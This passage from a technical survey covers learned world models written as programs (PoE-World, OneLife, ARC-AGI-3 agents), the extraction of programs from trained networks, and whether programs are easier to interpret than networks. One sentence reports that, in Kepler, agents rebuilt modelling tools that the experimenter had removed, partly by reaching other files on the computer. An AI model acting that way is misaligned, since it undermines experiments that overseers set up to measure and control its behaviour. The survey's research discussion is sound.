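PoE-World therefore has a language model write hundreds of small programs, each of which states one causal rule. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, one rule might be that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing "left" on a platform gives the player a certain speed to the left. Each rule becomes a probability distribution that favours its prediction but leaves some probability for other outcomes. A rule that doesn't apply gives every outcome the same probability. PoE-World multiplies the distributions together, raising each to the power of a weight θ:

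p(outcome) ∝ p₁(outcome)^θ₁ · p₂(outcome)^θ₂ · ...

Suppose the player presses "left" while standing against a wall. Rule A, that "left" moves the player left, gives probabilities of 0.8 for moving left, 0.1 for staying put and 0.1 for moving right. Rule B, that walls stop players, gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The model raises each probability to the power of its rule's weight, then multiplies the results for each outcome. If A has a weight of 1 and B a weight of 2, the products are 0.008, 0.064 and 0.001. Scaled to sum to 1, these give an 88% probability that the player stays put. Away from the wall, rule B has no effect, so the prediction is the same as rule A's.

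PoE-World can't train its rules by gradient descent, but their weights are ordinary numbers, so it can fit those to the record much as one trains a neural network. It then deletes the rules with very low weights. A wrong rule therefore does little harm, whereas WorldCoder has no way to reduce the influence of one faulty part of its program. In Montezuma's Revenge, WorldCoder's model let the player fly around the map and fire bullets that don't exist in the game.

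Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. For each game it saw a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, less than a minute of play, and then practised for at most 3,000 steps. The demonstrations only illustrated how the games work. The one for Montezuma's Revenge never scored a point. They also made a new version of each game by rearranging the same kinds of objects, for which PoE-World got no demonstration. The Pong scores below are the player's points minus the opponent's in a game to 21, and a score of 100 in Montezuma's Revenge means that the player reached the first key. PPO is a standard method for training a neural network by trial and error:

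| Player | Pong | New Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | New Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | -20.67 | -20.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing each action | -20.00 | -20.67 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder and a planner | -17.00 | -19.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World and a planner | -12.33 | -13.67 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | -21.00 | -18.66 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

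PoE-World learned much more from little data than the other methods did, but it still lost badly at Pong, where PPO overtook it after more than a million steps. It was also less reliable at Montezuma's Revenge than the table suggests. In a separate test, its planner reached the key in only five of nine attempts, and in only two without the hard constraints that rule out impossible scenes, such as a player sinking into the floor. The constraints hardly changed how often the model predicted the next frame correctly (about 31% of the time on random frames). They mainly kept its wrong predictions close enough to reality for the planner to use.

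PoE-World learns from lists of the objects in each frame, not from pixels. Separate software produces these lists, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adjust it by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two. PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge is more than 4,000 lines long, compared with fewer than 100 for WorldCoder's. A reader can understand each rule on its own, but a prediction may depend on several rules and their weights.

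### Learning from one unguided episode

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes OneLife, a similar system that gets less help. It has no demonstration, goal or reward, and learns from a single episode that ends if its character dies. It learns in a version of Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies. The zombies move partly at random, so even a perfect model could only give probabilities for their next positions.

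A language model explores the game, instructed to discover as many of its mechanics as possible. OneLife then proposes laws, each with a precondition and an effect. A fight with a zombie, for example, yields one law for the player's loss of health and another for the zombie's movement. Like PoE-World, OneLife weights the laws' predictions and multiplies them. But when OneLife fits the weights, each observed change affects only the weights of laws that applied at that moment and predicted something about it. For example, a change in the player's supplies doesn't affect the weight of a law about zombies.

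To test the model, Khan and colleagues mixed the true next state with altered ones that break the game's rules, such as a tool made without the necessary materials. The model had to give the true state the highest probability:

| Method | True state ranked first |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.5% |
| OneLife's laws, weights fitted by PoE-World's method | 10.8% |
| OneLife's laws, no fitted weights | 13.0% |
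| OneLife | 18.7% |

OneLife did better than PoE-World's method in 16 of 23 scenarios, but it still picked the wrong state more than 80% of the time. It also had direct access to the game's internal list of objects and their properties, which real environments don't provide.

The model was nevertheless accurate enough to compare some plans. In three scenarios, Khan and colleagues used it to simulate a good plan and a bad one, and the good plan did better each time. This is modest evidence, because guessing would get all three right one time in eight. In one scenario, the good plan was to make a sword before fighting zombies, and the bad plan was to fight them at once. The sword plan did twice as much damage per second in the real game, but only about 1.2 times as much in the model.

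### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests whether an AI system can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few buttons or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. In one game, clicking a tile changes its colour, and the level ends when every tile has the colour that a neighbouring symbol indicates. In later levels, a click also changes nearby tiles. The public set has 25 games with 183 levels in total. Other games are semi-private or private, and the benchmark's developers describe the public ones as easier.

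The score depends on how many actions the player uses. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, give the formula for a completed level as

min(115, 100·(h/a)²)

where h is roughly the median number of actions that people needed on their first attempt and a is the number the system used. Taking twice as many actions as people do therefore gives a score of 25. Later levels count for more. In a game with three levels, which have weights of 1, 2 and 3, a system that matches people on the first two but never finishes the third scores 50.

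World models are useful here because only actions in the real game count. Thinking, writing code and simulating the game are free. Several systems in 2026 therefore followed the same procedure:

1. Record every action and its result.
2. Have a language model write the game's rules as a Python program.
3. Run the program on the record, and revise it until its predictions match.
4. Search the program for a series of actions that completes the level.
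5. Carry out the actions, but stop and revise the program if a prediction fails.

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) divides this work between two agents, one that acts and one that writes the program. It also keeps notes in ordinary language for ideas too uncertain to put into code, and statistics on how each type of object has responded to each action. The games contain no randomness, so if the same action sometimes moves a block and sometimes doesn't, the model must be missing a relevant difference between those cases. OPINE-World uses the statistics to decide what to try next.

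With Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World scored 78.4% and completed 20 of the 25 games. Without the statistics, it scored 58.2% and completed 12. Courtis and colleagues examined nine games in which the two versions reached different levels. The full system encountered 920 different effects and the reduced one only 449, but each version's programs captured nearly all the effects it had encountered. The reduced version was therefore weaker mainly at choosing what to try, not at writing the program.

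Schema, another system of this kind, has a reported score of 98.98% on the public games. Lehmann and colleagues point out that it first played every game with Opus 4.8, then used a different model, Claude Fable 5, to replay those on which it had scored below 80, and kept the better result for each. The second attempt could only raise the score, so it isn't comparable to that of a system that plays each game once.

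Working out the goal can be harder than working out the rules, because every action tests the predicted rules but only completing a level confirms a goal. *Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can't act until its program reproduces the entire record. The system also guesses the goal before it has completed any level, by searching its program for reachable states that resemble progress, such as one where a colour disappears. Its first guess was right on 156 of the 179 levels it completed. In one of Lehmann and colleagues' runs, by contrast, the program repeatedly reproduced every observed step, but the system used 314 actions pursuing one wrong goal after another and completed no levels.

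### How much the program contributes

Courtis and colleagues report that OPINE-World raised Opus 4.8's score from 1.5% to 78.4%, but OPINE-World played the public games, and the 1.5% comes from the semi-private set. Lehmann and colleagues report that, with ARC Prize's standard setup, the model scored 1.5% on the semi-private set and 4.8% on the public games.

Most of the improvement may not come from the program either. Lehmann and colleagues' own system, Tycho, lets a language model keep notes, search the full record and run Python code. They tested it with Opus 4.8 under four rules about world models:

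| Rule | Score on public games |
|---|---|
| No world-model program | 79.07 |
| The player may write one | 85.36 |
| The player may ask a second agent to write one | 88.49 |
| A second agent repairs the program whenever it fails a test | 83.07 |

The first version wrote no world model and scored about the same as OPINE-World, though it used a higher reasoning-effort setting. Automatic repair made the programs' predictions much more accurate than the other rules did, but it led to a lower score than leaving the decision to the player. Each version played each game only once, so the order of the last three is uncertain.

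Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four other versions of one agent. The first had to describe the game in words, and the second also had to maintain a program. The third received regular prompts to simplify the program, a rough way of favouring a short description length. The fourth also had to make the program reproduce the record exactly:

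| Model and reasoning effort | Words only | Program | Simplified program | Simplified and tested program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.34 | not tested | not tested | 98.97 |
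| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 95.97 | not tested | not tested | 98.77 |

A program alone helped in only one of four comparisons. The tested program always did best, but used roughly two to three times as much computing as words alone. A better language model usually made more difference than any of these requirements. Skoutnev and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61.1 in an ordinary coding setup and 93.3 with Twin. But the same model scored about as high as it did with Twin in Rodionov's version without a required program.

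None of these comparisons has a baseline that uses no code. Rodionov's first version could still write short scripts for a single calculation, and some agents build a simulator without being asked. In *Kepler*, Wu (2026) tried to measure the effect of his modelling tools by removing them, but the agents rebuilt them, partly because they could still access other files on the computer.

The public games are no longer hard enough to distinguish the best systems. Wu's system, which he developed on the same games, scored 100 with Claude Opus 5. With Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol together, it scored 100 on 48 of 50 attempts at a game. When Lehmann and colleagues repeated their comparison with four newer models, every version averaged at least 98.68, with or without a program. A program still reduced the number of actions the two GPT-6.2 models took. Automatic repair did the same for the two Claude models,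 which didn't build a program unprompted. GPT-6.2 Sol reached 100 for about $31 of computing, less than four months after the same score cost $2,986 with Opus 5.

The semi-private games are a better test, because developers can't practise on them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the setup also preserved its internal reasoning between requests. Neither setup required a world-model program, but the model still described the games' mechanics as logical rules. It also invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning, and ARC Prize compares this shorthand to a domain-specific language.

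A strong model may therefore develop something like a program without being told to. But a shorthand the model invents is harder for an outside reader to understand than a Python file. The reasoning that the better setup preserved is also opaque to the people running the test. Requiring a program adds little to the newest models' scores, but it gives people an explicit hypothesis they can inspect and run.

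Even then, the program may not explain every action. In Wu's system, an action still goes ahead if the program crashes or makes no prediction. The record shows that this happened, but the program can't explain why the system chose that action.

### World models without an agent

All of these systems use their world models to act. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*, a research plan in AI safety, proposes building a world model without an agent, by searching for the shortest description of the data in a language that people can read. The model would predict the results of actions but wouldn't choose which to take, so people could study it and decide how to use it.

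The case for this plan rests on compression. A description can be much shorter than the data only if it captures regularities in them. For a corridor of 1,000 cells, a table of every move has 2,000 entries, but two rules, one for each direction, can replace them all. Recurring patterns become shared subroutines, as in library learning. The shortest description of a large body of data should therefore consist of reusable parts that correspond to real patterns in the world. If people also think in terms of those patterns, they should be able to recognise the parts.

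The plan itself concedes that the result could look like code golf, a pastime in which programmers compete to solve a task in as few characters as possible. Such programs are notoriously hard to read. The rule for leap years is a small example. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. A shorter test gives the same answers: a year divisible by 25 must be divisible by 16, and any other year by 4. In Python, this is

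y % (4 if y % 25 else 16) == 0

The compressed version captures a real regularity, but not in the form that people use. It no longer mentions centuries, so a reader who knows the calendar has to work out why it is correct.

*Modular induction*, another proposal, argues that a readable language wouldn't solve this problem. Solomonoff's prior uses Turing machine programs. Searching through Python programs instead would change the notation, but the shortest program could be just as tangled. The proposal therefore calls for modular structure, so that people can understand one part without understanding all the others.

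PoE-World is a partial example, since it keeps its rules separate and can drop one without rewriting the rest. Piriyakulkij and colleagues note that this comes from dividing the model into parts, not from using code. A neural network can also be divided this way, and a program need not be.

However, modular structure may make a model less accurate if the modules don't match how the world works. On one ARC-AGI-3 game, Courtis and colleagues required the program to keep the rules for each type of object in a separate section. Of the structures they compared, this one predicted unseen steps worst, even though it used more computing on average. Many effects involved several objects at once and didn't belong to any single type. The best programs kept a separate record of each object but worked out their interactions together.

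A more basic objection to the standalone plan is that it would need radically better program induction, because a blind search can find the shortest program only if that program is very short. Language models have weakened this objection for small worlds. In 2026 they wrote programs that reproduced every recorded step of unfamiliar games, sometimes after only a few dozen actions. But these games have no randomness, take place on a small grid and were designed for people to figure out. OneLife's results in a game with randomness were far weaker, even though it could read the game's internal state. These systems also search for a program that works rather than the shortest one.

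## Getting programs out of trained neural networks

Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, can adjust a network's weights but not a program's operations, which have no gradient to follow. Several methods therefore use it to train a network, then turn the trained network into a program.

### Programs with adjustable weights

The most direct method, continuous relaxation, gives every choice in a program a set of weights. It creates a halfway point between a plus sign and a times sign by computing both results and taking a weighted average. Suppose the unfinished program is x□x+2, where □ is either + or *, and the examples are 1→3, 2→6 and 3→11. If * has weight p and + has weight 1-p, the output is

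(1-p)·(x+x) + p·(x*x) + 2

The squared error over the three examples is 10(1-p)². It falls as p rises from 0 to 1, so gradient descent arrives at x*x+2.

A mixture can also fit the examples without being close to a correct program. If the task is to fill the hole in x+□ with 1, 2 or 3, and the example is 5→7, the right answer is 2. But an equal mixture of 1 and 3 also averages to 2, so it fits the example too. Rounding that mixture to a single choice gives x+1 or x+3, and both are wrong.

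Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues (2016), in *TerpreT*, tested whether gradient descent is a good way to search for programs. TerpreT is a language for describing a synthesis problem once and passing it to four different solvers. One uses gradient descent, treating each choice as a set of probabilities. The others are an integer linear programming solver, which optimises whole-number choices under linear constraints, the SMT solver Z3, and Sketch. All four received the same 12 tasks and the same examples:

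| Type of program | Tasks | Gradient descent | Integer linear programming | Z3 | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Circuit of logic gates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Code with free jumps between blocks | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Assembly code | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

The other solvers got one run of up to four hours per task. Gradient descent got up to 2,400 runs with different settings and starting points, and a task is marked as solved in the table if any of them succeeded. Z3 took 1.9 seconds to find a small circuit that adds bits. None of the 2,400 runs of gradient descent found the circuit in the normal time, and only three did when they ran five times as long.

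Gaunt and colleagues explain the failures with a simple puzzle. Some bits form a ring, the first bit is 0, and neighbouring bits must be equal, so every bit must be 0. Gradient descent gives each unknown bit a probability of being 1. From a random start, it often ends up with some stretches of 0s and others of 1s, separated by undecided bits. Each undecided bit stays at 50% because it sits between a 0 and a 1, and moving it towards one worsens the match with the other. The number of these dead ends grows exponentially with the size of the ring. Without special tuning, gradient descent solved the puzzle in 53% of runs with 8 bits, 14% with 16 and none with 32. The other solvers solve it easily.

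Gradient descent worked better when it had more components than the program needed, although extra components generally slow constraint solvers down. On the task of building one kind of logic gate out of others, it succeeded in 36% of runs with the minimum of two gates and 60% with three. This suggests training a model much larger than the program and then looking for the program inside it.

### MIPS

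The idea of extracting a program from a trained network is older than modern deep learning. It began with recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and store their memory in a list of numbers called the hidden state. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), Giles and others proposed in the early 1990s to group similar hidden states into clusters and treat each cluster as one state of a simple machine. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how to extract such a machine from a network that reports whether its input so far contains an odd number of 1s. This involves recording the hidden state after every input sequence, tracking which state each new symbol leads to, and merging states that have become identical. Two states, "odd" and "even", are enough for this task.

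Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole process, from training the network to printing Python code. Their method, MIPS, has five steps:

1. Train recurrent networks of different sizes and look for the smallest one that gets every test answer right.
2. Simplify its weights. Many sets of weights compute the same function, so MIPS transforms them in ways that leave the outputs unchanged but produce more zeros and whole numbers.
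3. Turn the hidden states into bits or whole numbers. If a hidden value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, for example, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5. The values are 1.5k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5, so the program can store k instead.
4. List how each state and input determine the next state and the output, then search for short formulas that reproduce the list.
5. Put the formulas into a Python loop.

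In a network that had learned to add binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS represented with two bits. One bit was the current digit of the answer and the other was the carry. If s and t are the next digits of the two numbers and c is the carry, MIPS's program sets the new digit to c XOR s XOR t, and the new carry to 1 if c+s+t is more than 1. This is ordinary column addition, which the network had learned from examples alone. Michaud and colleagues then used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the program adds binary numbers of any length.

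The simplification step matters most to a human reader. For the task of adding up the last five numbers, MIPS turned the simplified network into a program that stores those numbers and adds them. Without simplification, MIPS produced a correct program, but a reader could tell very little about its purpose from lines such as "next_a = -b+c+190".

In a January 2024 comparison, MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. MIPS alone solved 13, and GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11. These results don't establish which was better at synthesis, because GPT-4 Turbo had three tries and was given a single example ten items long, while the networks MIPS started from trained on thousands of examples at a time for at least 10,000 steps. Current language models are also far stronger than GPT-4 Turbo.

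Michaud and colleagues included only tasks that their networks learned with 100% test accuracy, but MIPS still couldn't produce a correct program for the other 30 of the 62. Sometimes noise put a few wrong entries in the list of states, so no short formula fitted. In other cases, such as finding the most common number so far, the network stored information in continuous quantities that didn't form clusters.

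Parts of MIPS also scale badly. To find which cluster stands for which bits, MIPS tries every possible assignment. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three, and about 21 trillion for four.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, extended the approach to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer processes a whole sequence at once. Its attention heads copy information between positions, and small networks between them do calculations at each position. In their Discrete Transformer, each head learns to copy one number from one position, and each small network usually takes only two numbers as input. After training, software identifies which position each head copies from, and the symbolic regression program PySR finds a formula for each small network.

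On 24 whole-number tasks, the extracted programs were perfect on 20, compared with 21 for MIPS. The Discrete Transformer also produced accurate programs for five tasks that MIPS can't handle because they involve continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object. But the networks are still small, and Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules PySR's standard operations can't express. So far, researchers have extended the method to new kinds of networks and data more than to harder problems.

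### Transformer Programs

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) changed the network before training so that it could always be converted into code afterwards. Their Transformer Program keeps each piece of information in a separate named variable, whereas an ordinary transformer mixes many pieces in the same list of numbers. Each attention head may read only certain variables and must follow a rule such as "find the nearest position that holds the same letter". The small feed-forward networks inside the transformer become lookup tables.

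These are all discrete choices, so training uses a continuous relaxation. At first a head reads a mixture of variables, and training gradually sharpens the mixture until only one variable remains. The trained network can then be converted into a Python program that computes exactly the same function.

Friedman and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks with inputs of at most 8 or 16 items. Accuracy was above 99% on five tasks (including sorting and reversing a list), 98.4% on another, and 75.7% on ranking items by frequency. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. The main reason is probably that training fails to find good programs, not that the restrictions rule them out, since people can write a perfect Transformer Program by hand for many of these tasks. Gradient descent similarly failed to find circuits in TerpreT.

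On a more practical task, labelling the names of people, places and organisations in news articles, a Transformer Program scored 76.1 on a standard measure, while an ordinary transformer of similar size scored 70.5. Both models were very small by current standards.

Those accuracies count each item of an answer separately. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, also counted how often the whole answer was right:

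| Task | Items correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often each item occurs | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Sort | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Reverse | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Add, with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Rank by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Add | 75.12% | 2.73% |

Changes to the training data later raised the share of correct sums to 76.30%. Lee and colleagues also measured how much the conversion can reduce accuracy. One addition network got 90.50% of answers right while its choices were still mixtures, but the program extracted from it at that moment got 14.16% right, because most of what the network had learned was in the mixtures.

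The code did help explain errors. The counting program had a perfect score on its test sample, but for a list of seven 4s it answered six. The code showed that the program had counted seven correctly but then had to choose from a list of possible answers that stopped at six, because no training example had seven as its answer. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained the network from five starting points. All five new networks were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven items.

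The frequency-ranking program was harder to follow. Lee and colleagues could trace one wrong answer to a correct count with an unhelpful weight, but they couldn't work out the program's overall method. Friedman and colleagues had similar trouble with a sorting program. It was about 300 lines long, not counting a table of weights, and used rules of thumb, such as looking for a 1 when filling the early positions and a 4 when filling later ones. They concede that such programs can be "complicated and non-intuitive".

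### Policies that imitate a network

A program can also copy a network's behaviour without anyone looking inside the network. Researchers have used this approach mainly for programmatic policies, which are programs that choose an agent's actions. They first train a network to do the task, then search for a program that chooses the same actions.

Fitting a program only to recordings of the network in control tends to fail. If a network always keeps a car near the middle of the road, the recordings contain no examples of what to do at the edge. A program that makes one small mistake may drift there and then make larger ones. The usual remedy is to let the program drive, compute what the network would have done in each situation, add these examples to the data and fit the program again.

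VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, does this with decision trees. It gives more weight to situations where the wrong action would have serious consequences, such as the moment before a ball passes the paddle. On a version of Pong that supplies positions as numbers instead of pixels, its tree played perfectly.

PIRL, also from 2018, searches for short programs to control a simulated racing car. Its programs drove more slowly than the network they imitated, but steered more smoothly and worked better on new tracks. A network may do things that no short program can copy, so PROPEL (2019) repeatedly adds a small neural correction to the current program, improves the combination by gradient descent, and finds a new program that imitates the result. Its programs outperformed those of earlier methods.

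Results like PIRL's on new tracks led many researchers to conclude that programs generalise better than networks. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and Zilles, 2025) re-examined the experiments of four papers and found that networks could generalise just as well after simple changes to their training. One change was to give a simpler network the same few inputs as the program. Another was to reward caution, since an agent that drives slowly copes better with an unfamiliar road. The programs' advantage therefore came at least partly from how the experiments were set up.

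Rajabpour and colleagues conclude only that these benchmarks can't reveal any advantage programs may have. They call for tasks that need constructs such as a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first one removed. For example, checking that nested brackets of several kinds match requires remembering every bracket that is still open. A program with a stack can do this at any depth, but a network with fixed memory runs out of it when the nesting is deep enough.

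### Is training itself program synthesis?

Many interpretability researchers suspect that ordinary training is already a kind of program synthesis. According to this hypothesis, networks succeed because gradient descent finds simple procedures made of reusable parts. A "program" here can be any computation built from small steps that each depend on only a few inputs, even if it isn't written in a programming language.

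The clearest example is a small transformer that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100+50 is 37. It trained on about 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. It soon knew these by heart but did no better than chance on the rest. After much more training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose quite suddenly to nearly 100%, a phenomenon known as grokking. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what had changed. The network had learned to represent each number as an angle and to add the angles. To choose the sum of a and b, it gave each possible answer c a score made up of terms of the form

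cos(2πk(a+b-c)/113)

for a few whole numbers k. For the right answer, a+b-c is a multiple of 113, so every cosine equals 1. For wrong answers the terms partly cancel. A memorised table and this method fit the training pairs equally well, so the data alone can't explain the switch. In this case the training also penalised large weights, which favoured the general method.

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues found similar evidence in a larger network, InceptionV1, which recognises objects in photographs. They traced its connections and found that its car detector combines detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, which in turn combine detectors for simpler shapes. Detectors for many different objects use the same edge and curve detectors, much as programs share subroutines.

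Other evidence is less direct. A network that generalises well from correctly labelled photographs can also memorise the same photographs with random labels, so its size doesn't determine whether it generalises or memorises. A preference for simple programs would explain this, because real labels follow rules and random ones don't. Networks with different designs also often develop similar internal representations, as if they had learned the same solution. But both findings have other possible explanations.

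The hypothesis has two gaps, which its supporters acknowledge. First, nobody has defined what it means for a set of weights to contain a particular program. Gradually changing the weights can turn a network that memorises into one that calculates, and no point along the way marks the switch. Weights that have no effect may provide a partial answer. A network with a hundred dead neurons, which never respond to any input, behaves exactly like a smaller network, so structure can appear and disappear even though the weights change smoothly.

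The second gap is that nobody knows why gradient descent would find simple programs. In TerpreT, gradient descent did badly even on tiny programs. If training does find programs, large networks must represent them in a way that makes the search much easier, and a theory would have to explain how.

One objection is that the inside of most networks looks nothing like a program. Supporters reply by citing a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording studied a simple microprocessor running video games as if it were a brain, for instance by disabling single transistors. They failed to work out how it processed information, although it was certainly running a program. The reply is fair, but supporters could use it to excuse almost any failure to find a program, so the hypothesis needs predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

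Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, tested the idea that a network that has found a short program should also work on inputs longer than those it trained on. They trained small but otherwise ordinary transformers on inputs of up to 50 items and tested them on up to 150. They then translated each network into a version of RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The direct translation of a four-layer network that finds the most common letter in a string had 16,201,616 lines. Their software then removed everything that made little difference to the answers, leaving three lines that count the letters, turn the counts into scores and choose the highest.

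They counted a translation as successful if a short program gave the same answer as the network at least 90% of the time:

| Type of task | Network handled longer inputs | Program recovered | Network failed on longer inputs | Program recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as matched brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

This fits the hypothesis well, at least for small networks and artificial tasks. But the programs also had to match the networks on the longer inputs, including any mistakes the networks made there. Those mistakes may follow no simple rule, even if the networks' methods for short inputs do.

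Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied. They think the model is more likely to contain small programs for particular jobs. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) offers some support for this view. It used a language model to write code that imitates single attention heads in other language models, and found that the code could replace some heads without substantially changing a model's behaviour.

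If the hypothesis is right, a trained network is a program in a notation that nobody can read yet, and better tools could translate it. That would weaken the case for searching for programs directly, since training is much better at finding solutions to large problems. People might still not understand the translation, though. A person would write addition on the 113-hour clock as (a+b) % 113, while a faithful translation of the network would be full of sines and cosines. The reader would have to work out, as Nanda and colleagues did, that the program does modular addition.

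## Are programs easier to understand than neural networks?

A person can follow every line of a program and still not know what it is for. For example, they might not recognize clock addition when it is written in sines and cosines. Whether programs are easier to understand than neural networks therefore depends on what counts as understanding.

### Three kinds of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complains that researchers call models interpretable without defining the term. He distinguishes three kinds of transparency.

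A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The whole model may be much larger than the part that one prediction uses. A decision tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions can have more than a million endings, but following one case takes only 20 answers. A program with a loop can be short and still take many steps to work through. For example, a program can find the greatest common divisor of two numbers by replacing the pair (A, B) with (|A-B|, min(A, B)) until the pair stops changing. Starting from (84, 36), this gives (48, 36), (12, 36), (24, 12), (12, 12), (0, 12) and (12, 0), so the answer is 12. Starting from (999, 1), the same one-line rule takes 1,000 rounds.

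A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a branch of a medical decision tree might test whether a patient's blood pressure is over 150. Lipton warns that such explanations can be fragile. In a model that adds up weighted factors, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age.

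Algorithmic transparency concerns how the model was learned. For simple linear models, one can prove that training reaches a single best solution, but there is no such proof for deep networks. Program synthesis methods also differ in transparency. When an enumerator that tries shorter programs first returns x*x+2, we know that no shorter program fits the examples, but when a language model returns the same line, nobody can say much about why it produced that one.

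Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable by nature. A long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### The case for programs

The argument for programs has five premises:

1. A program consists of discrete steps with fixed meanings, so a reader can carry them out one by one.
2. Its parts have names and can be reused, so a reader has to understand each subroutine only once.
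3. A reader can trace the effects of a local change.
4. Programmers have tools for debugging code, testing it and proving things about it.
5. People designed programming languages around concepts they already use, such as lists, conditions and counting.

If all five hold, a person should find it easier to work out what a program does, and why, than to do the same for a network with the same job.

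*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) relies mainly on the first premise. It learns programs that decide which job a factory should do next, and argues that users can step through a few conditions to see which branch the program took. One program gives priority to the job with the most work remaining if

1.00 + 0.79·LD - 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO - 0.84·JD - 1.84·ST > 0

Here AO is high when many operations are available, and ST is high when operation times vary a lot. A reader can calculate the total by hand and see that varied operation times count against the rule. But the condition is a small linear model, so Lipton's warning about weights applies to it.

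Only some of the premises hold for every program. All programs run in discrete steps, and tools exist for proving things about them. Michaud and colleagues, for example, could prove that the addition program they extracted from a network works for numbers of any length. Any program can also reuse code, but the reused parts may not have meaningful names, as Stitch's fn_42 shows. Whether a reader can trace the effects of a change depends on how the author divided up the program. If every part reads and writes the same variables, changing one line can affect any other part.

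The fifth premise applies to single operations more than to their combinations. For example, the shortened leap-year test used ordinary operators but hid the rule about centuries. Alex Flint, in *Search versus design* (2020), points out that most valid Python programs are tangles that no software company would accept. Readable programs are a small minority, and people write them deliberately. If a synthesiser looks only for a program that fits, the result may not have meaningful names, separate parts or familiar combinations of operations. *DiPRL* (2026), which learns policies made of if-else rules, acknowledges that researchers still need to verify whether these policies improve interpretability.

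### Labels that may not match the world

John Wentworth (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that symbolic models are no easier to understand than neural networks. His example is a small causal model in which the season affects both whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is used. Either can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The model looks easy to understand, but its calculations don't depend on the words "season" and "sprinkler". The same diagram could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

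A reader who saw random strings instead of labels in a symbolic model would have to work out what each part represents. Wentworth considers this the central problem of interpretability and thinks it is the same for symbolic models and neural networks. Labels can even mislead readers into thinking they know what a part represents when nobody has checked.

A function's name in a learned program can also be misleading. Suppose a function called is_tree returns true when most of a picture is green. From the name, you would expect it to recognise a bare oak, but anyone who reads the code will know that it can't, without having to test it. A neuron's definition is harder to read because it is a long list of weights on other neurons. The program's advantage shrinks as more layers of definitions separate a function's name from the raw input.

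Some program synthesis researchers reply that the meaning can come from the space of programs being searched. The designers decide what the building blocks represent before the search begins. In a 2015 model by Brenden Lake and colleagues, every program draws a handwritten character from pen strokes, so each part of a learned program is a stroke or a way of joining strokes. Similarly, a program for analysing measurements over time can combine a trend, a repeating cycle and a sudden change, and a reader can see at once whether it includes a cycle. This approach only works where people already know the right building blocks.

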